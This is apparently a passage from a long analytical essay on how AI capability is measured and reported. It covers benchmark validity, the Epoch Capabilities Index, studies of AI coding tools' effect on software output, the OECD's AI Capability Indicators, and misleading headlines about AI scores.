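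More attempts helped, but less than one might expect. AI News' *maybe ai agents can be lawyers after all* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 45 percent on APEX-Agents when it had "a few more cracks at the problem". If every attempt at every task had an independent 29.8 percent chance of success, just two attempts would have given 51 percent. The model was evidently failing many of the same tasks each time, so more retries would not have brought it near the 84 percent that METR's curve implies.

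The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula, which squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, can explain only a little of Opus 4.6's low average of 0.50 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation stops an AI after five times the human number of moves, so every level that Opus 4.6 finished earned at least 4 percent. The levels it finished therefore carried no more than an eighth of the total weight, and without squaring its score would have been at most 2.5 percent.

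The harness may have lowered Opus 4.6's score more. Harness features that preserved private reasoning and condensed the record nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, but nobody appears to have published a run of Opus 4.6 with equivalent features. The Remote Labor Index has the same gap, because the Center for AI Safety gave later models a better harness without rerunning Opus 4.6.

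### A review of 445 benchmarks

Problems of this kind are common in published benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, excluded another 77, and answered a fixed set of questions about each remaining benchmark.

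About a fifth of the papers didn't define the ability they set out to test. Among those that did, 48 percent used a definition that experts dispute, as with "harmlessness". So only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a generally agreed definition. Slightly more than half of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to.

Many test-makers also used convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they were easy to obtain. Twelve percent relied on it entirely and another 27 percent in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, the American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would not predict how it handles the same methods with awkward numbers, where language models often struggle.

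Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The scores on APEX-Agents show why these matter. Opus 4.6 scored 29.8 percent, about six points above the previous record, which *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen et al., 2026) had reported the month before as 24.0 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercor's chief executive, quoted by AI News, called Opus's rise from 18.4 to 29.8 percent "insane". With 480 tasks, a six-point gain over the record is only about twice the standard error of the difference, just enough to pass the usual test of significance, if one treats the two sets of results as independent.

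Bean and colleagues recommend that test-makers define the ability they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of reused material, prepare for models having seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It defines its subject clearly, but a model can answer wrongly because of poor reading or arithmetic as well as poor reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had entered their training data.

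The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76 percent of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference, and it ended before any of the four tests in the table appeared.

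### The recommendations applied to two measures

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues follows the first recommendation well by reporting each of its ten abilities separately, so a reader who disagrees with the definition can still use the parts. But it is statistically weak because, without a fixed dataset, nobody can say how much a score of 57 would change if another grader chose the questions. Several graders could measure this with little effort by scoring the same model independently.

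The measure of human-like cognitive performance is weakest in how it separates abilities, because it counts sight and hearing again under working memory. Its validity also depends on research on people, which may not apply to machines.

The Remote Labor Index has almost the opposite strengths. It uses whole projects with their original files, whereas fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also kept most projects private and analysed the failures.

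But the index measures the model together with its tools and budget. An animation may fail because the model is poor at design, because the usual software has no Linux version, or because the budget ran out. Rerunning one model with different tools and budgets would separate these causes. The sample also excludes some kinds of project, so it doesn't represent remote work as a whole. The automation rate is best read as a rate for self-contained projects, most of them creative.

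### One number for many benchmarks

If each test has its own faults, averaging over many of them might cancel some out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does something more careful than averaging, because models seldom take all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, describes the approach behind it. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test questions together. A standard form of the model is

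expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 88 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one. The formula puts A two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so their difficulties are four units apart. If model B scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark and model C scores 50 percent on the hard one, then C is four units more capable than B. Model A's results on both benchmarks make this comparison possible, even though B and C have no benchmark in common.

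The ECI's units have no natural size, so Epoch fixes the scale with two models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A difference of 20 points therefore equals the gap between those two models. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's time horizon, by contrast, ties ability to something outside the test, the hours a person needs. The ECI gives up that outside reference so that it can include many kinds of benchmark.

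A single number is a good summary only if benchmarks rank models in largely the same order, as they often did in early 2026. Opus 4.6 had the top published score on APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index, GDPval-AA and ARC-AGI-3, although the tasks ranged from legal research to games without instructions. *Frontier Lag* also found that two of its main results kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with Artificial Analysis' index, which it could do for 55 percent of the papers.

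AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Human test scores show a similar pattern, and a general factor accounts for much of it. In AI, the pattern could have a simpler explanation, which is that newer models are better at nearly everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated capability without using information about release dates or computing, yet its estimates rose steadily with time. Much of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect how recent the models are.

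Release date alone can make scores on two tests correlate strongly. Suppose that on each test, nine-tenths of the variation among models comes from their release date, and the remaining tenth comes from strengths that are unrelated between the tests. The two scores would have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but zero among models released in the same month. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren for the same reason, since older children are taller and know more words. A human general factor, by contrast, appears among adults of the same age.

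A fairer test for a general factor in machines would compare models of similar date and training budget. Even if scores on different tests still correlated, the reason could be that companies all train their models for the same commercial uses. The correlation would not show that a single process inside the model produced it, or that the model's abilities were organized like those of people.

The factor also depends on which tests are included. *Frontier Lag* lists five groups of benchmarks in the ECI: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Hearing and long-term memory storage have no group, so a model could gain or lose either with little effect on its index. Even when benchmarks agree on how models rank, the top model may still perform poorly. Opus 4.6 led the Remote Labor Index while failing 96 percent of it. The ECI is useful for following progress when individual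 benchmarks saturate, but someone deciding whether a model can do a particular job needs the results for that kind of work.

### From code to released software

Criterion validity is harder to check because it requires a record of what people produced with the models. Software has the best records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI.

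One study compared three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers record their work in commits, each a bundle of related changes. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The gains were much smaller for outcomes closer to a finished product.

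| Outcome | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified model with one stage, in which code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight:

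output = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If *X* rises from 1 to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent. Under these assumptions, a model could keep improving at coding tests for years with almost no further effect on releases, until AI or a reorganised team eased the load on the people at the next stage.

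If a developer puts twice as many features into each release, output rises but the count of releases stays the same. Demirer and colleagues also rely mainly on public projects and can judge quality only indirectly, so they looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

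### One company's target for pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company for 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

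Not all of that rise came from AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold at the April level of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them not statistically significant, but He and colleagues argue that these methods remove some of AI's effect along with the monthly changes. They think the company is such a favourable setting that its gains are closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

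The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase in pull requests did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. If the extra tokens accounted for the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens, excluding the cost of review.

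This study covers the release of Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was more than double that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The study might therefore have shown whether a better score leads to more output. But He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of either model, because each release coincided with a steep rise in how much the developers used AI. They found an equally large effect when they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no launch. Demirer and colleagues report that their effects follow the timing of major launches, but a general upward trend in use could also produce some of that pattern.

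### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

One possible reason for the gap between test scores and output is that people can't check AI's work fast enough. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Pull requests by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to approval. The company responded by moving much of the reviewing to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

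Code that developers later had to undo did not become more common. This could mean much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, in which case the bottleneck was partly a company rule. It could also mean defects had not yet surfaced. The study by He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code was to maintain.

Slow adoption is the main rival explanation. The company's developers produced about 1.5 times as much three months after they started using AI and about twice as much after nine months. The increase could mean that people needed time to learn, or that the models improved during those months. Slow adoption can't fully explain why Demirer and colleagues' developers made 2.8 times the commits but only 1.3 times the releases, because those developers were already using the tools. It is a better explanation for the app marketplaces, where customers may take more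 than three months to discover a good new product.

Much of the additional code may not have been worth releasing. The seventeenfold rise in lines of code can't represent seventeen times as much useful software. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the unused apps were poor or undiscovered, and neither study put a value on the code. On present evidence, bottlenecks probably explain a good part of the gap, since both studies found that gains shrank or work piled up where people had to make decisions.

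If that is right, a coding benchmark can be a valid test of writing code and still poorly predict how much software a company ships. Better evidence would come from giving similar people different models for the same work. METR's pilot on speeding up a training program did this, and people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored nearly four times as high as Opus 4.6, although it also had a better harness. The higher score went with faster work in this case, but the gain in speed was not proportional to the gain in score, and one task can't establish the usual relation.

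### What can go wrong with each kind of measure

A cognitive test can isolate an ability and still predict little about work. Nobody has shown how many more invoices a firm could process, or bugs it could fix, if a model gained ten points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Improving some abilities may not increase output at all. A firm that gives its agent a good filing system might barely notice an improvement in the model's own memory, while a small improvement in the model's ability to judge its own mistakes could save hours of review. Researchers need to compare such scores with output in many workplaces before they can assume that equal points on a cognitive scale have equal value.

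Economic measures are based on output, so they also reflect everything else that affects it. A price cut makes a model look better per dollar without changing it, and a rise in freelancers' fees would increase the savings from AI without improving its work. Organisation can matter as much as either. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The same developers had access to the same models in both. Someone judging the models by the older repositories alone would have concluded that they were barely useful.

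## Reporting capability to people outside the field

Researchers who use these measures can look up the conditions behind a score. Most other people see the score in a headline or a social media post, often without them. To interpret the score, they may need to know the task set, the standard of success, the people used for comparison, the budget, the harness, the date and the uncertainty. A headline doesn't have room for all seven, so its writer has to judge which omission would mislead readers most.

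### A time horizon mistaken for working time

METR's time horizon chart has reached an unusually wide audience. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used it to claim that AGI is close, people worried about AI safety have cited it as evidence of a coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

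A 12-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds, at a given rate, on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work unsupervised for 12 hours, a misreading that a main author of the method put first in a list of clarifications for METR (2026). An agent that works six times as fast as a skilled person would spend only about two hours on such a task. Anyone who reports "12 hours" therefore has to add that these are a skilled person's hours and say how often the agent succeeds.

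Another mistake is to leave out which tasks were measured. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says METR found that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The article mentions software development two sentences earlier, but a reader who remembers only the quoted sentence will think it covers everything AI does. Marcus found the same mistake in social media posts about METR's original paper. None of the posts he saw mentioned that a result about software might not extend to other kinds of thinking, although METR had never claimed that it did.

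"Twice as good" is also a poor description of a doubled horizon. With the slope from the earlier example, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate on a task at the old horizon from 50 to 65 percent. According to the note for METR, doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation either. An agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If eight ten-minute interventions become four twenty-minute ones, the supervisor still spends 80 minutes on them.

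The value of a 50 percent success rate depends on whether someone checks the work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. A developer who reviews everything can keep the good half and may find the system transformative. The same system is a disaster for a company that sends the results straight to customers, because such a company needs a success rate of 95 to 99.9 percent, depending on the field.

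Reports often omit the uncertainty as well. METR once put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the clarifications, the true figure could be three and a half hours or six and a half, and it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. "About five hours, but possibly two or twenty" would be a more honest report than a figure that looks exact to the minute.

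Longer horizons will be even harder to explain. If METR someday reports a three-year horizon, readers will want to know whether the AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. They couldn't tell from METR's suite, as the note describes it, because none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

Careful wording doesn't always prevent misreporting. METR published its caveats, and MIT Technology Review devoted an article to the misreadings. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a summary of that article, still misdescribed METR's most famous output as a bar chart of hacking and self-replication tasks. Witkin sees the popularity of METR's graph as a worrying sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous and fits a story they already accept.

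### Near-expert work and 97 percent failure

In autumn 2025, people following AI news could read, within a few weeks of each other, reports that AI was nearly as good as professionals and that it failed at almost all professional work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported the first GDPval results. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported the Remote Labor Index results with the claim that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". A single model, GPT-5, won 39 percent of its GDPval comparisons but completed 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects.

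The most important fact missing from both headlines was which tasks were tested. Each headline used a label much broader than the tasks themselves. The "knowledge work" was mainly office documents, and the "remote work" was mainly design, video and audio. A graphic designer and an accountant would each have learned more from the kind of work tested than from the percentage.

Even within GDPval, whether models reached "expert territory" depended on the type of file. On plain text, GPT-5 won 22 percent of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent. On spreadsheets, PDFs, slides and other formats, Claude won 45 to 50 percent. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better, which would mean that part of the near-expert score reflected presentation. OpenAI did not explain the gap, and the plain-text tasks may have been different kinds of work.

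OpenAI also said that the models were about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. The Decoder noted that this claim counted only the model's running time and price. With review and rework included, GPT-5's saving shrank to 1.18-fold.

United Nations University made a different mistake when it described the 2.5 percent success rate as "for the easy stuff" because the benchmark leaves out customer service, project management and other work that requires live contact with people. Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end programming, and programming is one of the things AI does best, so it is unclear whether the exclusions raised or lowered the score.

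The article recommends citing the result in reply to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. It mentions that models were improving, but a score from one month is a weak answer to a prediction about the next five years. By November 2026, the best agent failed 59 percent of the projects, down from 97.5 percent, so anyone who repeats the old figure should give its date.

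### A game score reported as AGI

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games became part of a story that AGI had arrived. Many news reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses.

Mentioning the harness would have corrected the comparison between the models, but correcting the claim about AGI required telling readers that the tasks were 55 short games that involve no language.

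The human comparison misled people in the opposite direction. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored below 50 percent on the public games, but readers who heard that humans score 100 percent would think Astra had only just caught up with an ordinary person. Astra was probably far better than a typical person at these games, though it still fell short of most definitions of AGI.

A report that uses the term "AGI" should state whose definition it uses. Readers of Forrester's headline, for example, couldn't have known that it used Forrester's own definition. Governments have a more detailed option from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has proposed that human-level general intelligence could mean reaching the top level on each of nine scales.

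### The OECD's described levels

In June 2025 the OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD paper by the team behind the indicators, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The paper argues that nobody really knows what this score implies about using AI in the economy. The indicators therefore replace scores with written descriptions of what AI can do.

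Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The table gives the OECD's ratings, with examples adapted from its descriptions.

| Scale | Level in November 2024 | Example at that level | Example one level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Score an essay | Hold a conversation that depends on context |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recognise a particular person | Take turns with others at a junction |
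| Problem solving | 2 | Solve a physics problem stated in technical terms | Solve one stated in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy | Write a funny, personal wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Do someone's weekly shopping on a budget | Work out how an unfamiliar door handle works |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Summarise a text or write a program | Do household tasks in changing conditions |
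| Vision | 3 | Recognise faces | Guide a robot through varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Move toy blocks from a table to a container | Set a table for a meal |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carry supplies around a hospital | Carry supplies and also clean |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where these existed and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of single systems and their own judgement. The evidence was therefore much stronger for some scales than for others. For vision, they rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none level 5. For social interaction, they had few tests, so they compared systems such as ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO with the scale's descriptions. They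 rated both at level 2, ChatGPT because of its memory and AIBO partly because it has a body.

The OECD report is not entirely clear about how a system earns a level. One chapter requires the system to show "most aspects" of a level reliably, while another says that a rated system can reproduce all of them. The difference affects the language rating. The experts gave the best models a 3 even though these models invent facts, are weak at analytical reasoning and can't learn as they go. If the rule had required every aspect, the rating would have been 2.

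Each of the nine ratings reflects the best kind of AI for that ability, so together they don't describe any single system. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models got a 2. The 2 for problem solving comes from older software that follows formal rules, and OECD staff put language models at 1. Someone who took the table as a profile of ChatGPT would overestimate its creativity and problem solving. But some of the examples may make language models look too weak. Many people would say a 2024 chatbot could write a passable wedding speech from a few facts about the couple, yet that task is two levels above the language models' rating.

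A described level shows policymakers what to watch for next. For example, a ministry planning care for elderly people can see that robots were at level 2 for manipulation, while unloading a dishwasher is at level 4 and helping someone dress is at level 5. Officials could conclude that better chatbots alone wouldn't relieve a shortage of carers, which a language benchmark couldn't have shown them. The OECD says the indicators show where AI could technically perform key tasks but don't predict whether it will replace workers.

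On the same scales, the game results in the Astra story have some bearing on problem solving and learning, but none on whether a machine could dress a person or look after a resentful teenager. The proposed standard may be too strict, however, because two of the OECD's nine scales are about robots. A system could match human cognitive and social abilities, which is how the OECD describes AGI, and still miss level 5 on both robot scales.

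### How quickly the levels date

The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024, seven months before publication. They had not rated OpenAI's o3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models that were well known by publication. Of the models in the earlier table of METR's time horizons, only GPT-4 was released before November 2024. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but in July the report's web page still described the indicators as a beta version, and the OECD does not seem to have published new ratings.

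The descriptions should last longer than the ratings, since "Set a table for a meal" will mean the same thing in 2030. The problem-solving rating is probably out of date already. Level 3 includes mathematics and science problems stated in everyday words, like those in standardised tests, and later models have done well on much harder mathematics. A government that uses the indicators should print the date of each rating beside it.

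The date matters more now that the OECD uses the levels to study jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, calculates the gap between the abilities each occupation requires and what AI can currently do. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* lists gaps of 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 5.8 for legal occupations and 6.4 for community and social services.

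A described capability level can evidently lose its caveats in news coverage as easily as a test score can. Wealth Professional began its article by saying that the analysis identified workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk" and that many clerical workers face it "now". Further down, it explained that the index doesn't forecast job losses. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* made the same point more prominently and added that the effects depend on costs, regulation and what employers choose to do.

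A low total gap can also mislead because one missing ability may block a whole job. Suppose a waiter's job requires level 4 in manipulation, robots are at level 2, and AI meets every other requirement. The total gap is only 2, but a robot still couldn't do the job. A job with small gaps in six abilities could have a larger total even though AI could already help with most of its tasks. The nine separate gaps are more useful than the total for anyone deciding what to retrain for.

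According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, business, finance and parts of management. That may already have happened. If the working paper used the November 2024 ratings, it probably understates the exposure of programmers, many of whom now have agents write much of their code.

### What readers take from a claim

Headlines and social media posts show that misreadings happen, but not how many readers they mislead. The OECD's claim that hardly anyone outside the field understands benchmark results is plausible, but *From PISA to AI* cites no experiment with readers to support it. An experiment could show randomly assigned groups the same result in different words, such as "human-level", "won 48 percent of comparisons" or "AGI". Each group would predict how often the AI succeeds at several named tasks, and the researchers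 would compare these predictions with its actual results. Without such evidence, it is hard to say whether a caveat in an article's second paragraph corrects the impression left by a misleading headline.

Readers can also understand a score and still draw the wrong conclusion. According to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that users want to know whether AI will help with their own task but usually see only a general measure of quality. They then run into errors where they most need help.

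Suppose an AI reviews contract clauses correctly 95 percent of the time. Nine-tenths of the clauses are routine, and it gets 99 percent of those right. The rest are unusual, and it gets 59 percent of those right. A lawyer who handles most of the routine clauses herself might give the AI equal numbers of both kinds, and it would then be right only 79 percent of the time. The published 95 percent was accurate, but it didn't describe her use of the AI. If the results for routine and unusual clauses had been reported separately, she could have anticipated this. Gans's argument is theoretical, so it explains how such disappointment could arise but doesn't show how common it is.

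### "Human-level" or "does this work for this price?"

"Human-level" is a useful term because everyone knows roughly what people can do. The OECD argues that without a comparison with human abilities, even AI researchers can't tell how a benchmark result relates to real tasks. METR's chart probably became famous for the same reason, since people can understand hours of human work without knowing what a logistic curve is.

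But calling AI "human-level" can lead people to assume abilities that nobody has tested. A teenager with top marks in a reading test can almost certainly remember a conversation the next day, but the same inference often fails for AI. As OECD staff point out, ChatGPT can outperform most students on PISA tests, but this doesn't show that it could manage a rowdy classroom or put a tile on a roof. The phrase also leaves unclear which humans the AI is being compared with.

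Whether an AI can do a particular task for a particular price is easier to check. A small firm can give an AI twenty of its old invoices, count the ones it processes correctly, add the cost of checking them and compare the total with a bookkeeper's fee. The firm doesn't need a theory of intelligence, and it will soon find out if the seller exaggerated. The seller also has to name a task, and doing so would have prevented most of the mistakes in the reports on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

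The price question works badly for rare and dangerous abilities. Suppose an AI breaks into a well-protected network in one attempt out of 50. Nobody would buy it for legitimate security work, so a report on useful work per dollar might leave this ability out. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who can afford 50 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting in at least once. For such abilities, the public needs to know the worst thing the system has done, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded.

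Some abilities also have no price because they are too new. There is no standard fee for proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. A system that proved one would add almost nothing to an economic measure that year, but the proof might be better evidence of what AI could do next than a thousand invoices processed more cheaply.

Work done per dollar is the better starting point for most decisions about buying AI or planning for its effects on jobs. "Human-level" is acceptable when the writer names the task and the group of people used for comparison, as in "about as accurate as a newly qualified accountant at simple tax returns". Neither measure is enough for decisions about safety, which need a separate account of what the system could do if misused or unsupervised.

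### Two headlines rewritten

A writer with room for only a few conditions can start with the ones that would most change what readers conclude. For the Remote Labor Index, the kind of work and the date matter much more than sampling error. Six successes in 240 projects are compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 5 percent, and any rate in that range would mean that AI failed nearly all the projects.

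United Nations University told readers that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". An accurate version would be "In tests published in October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on six of 240 freelance projects, most of them in design, video and audio."

The Decoder's headline was "OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work". It could have read "OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, on 220 clearly specified office tasks, professionals rated the best AI model's work at least equal to an expert's in 48 percent of comparisons."
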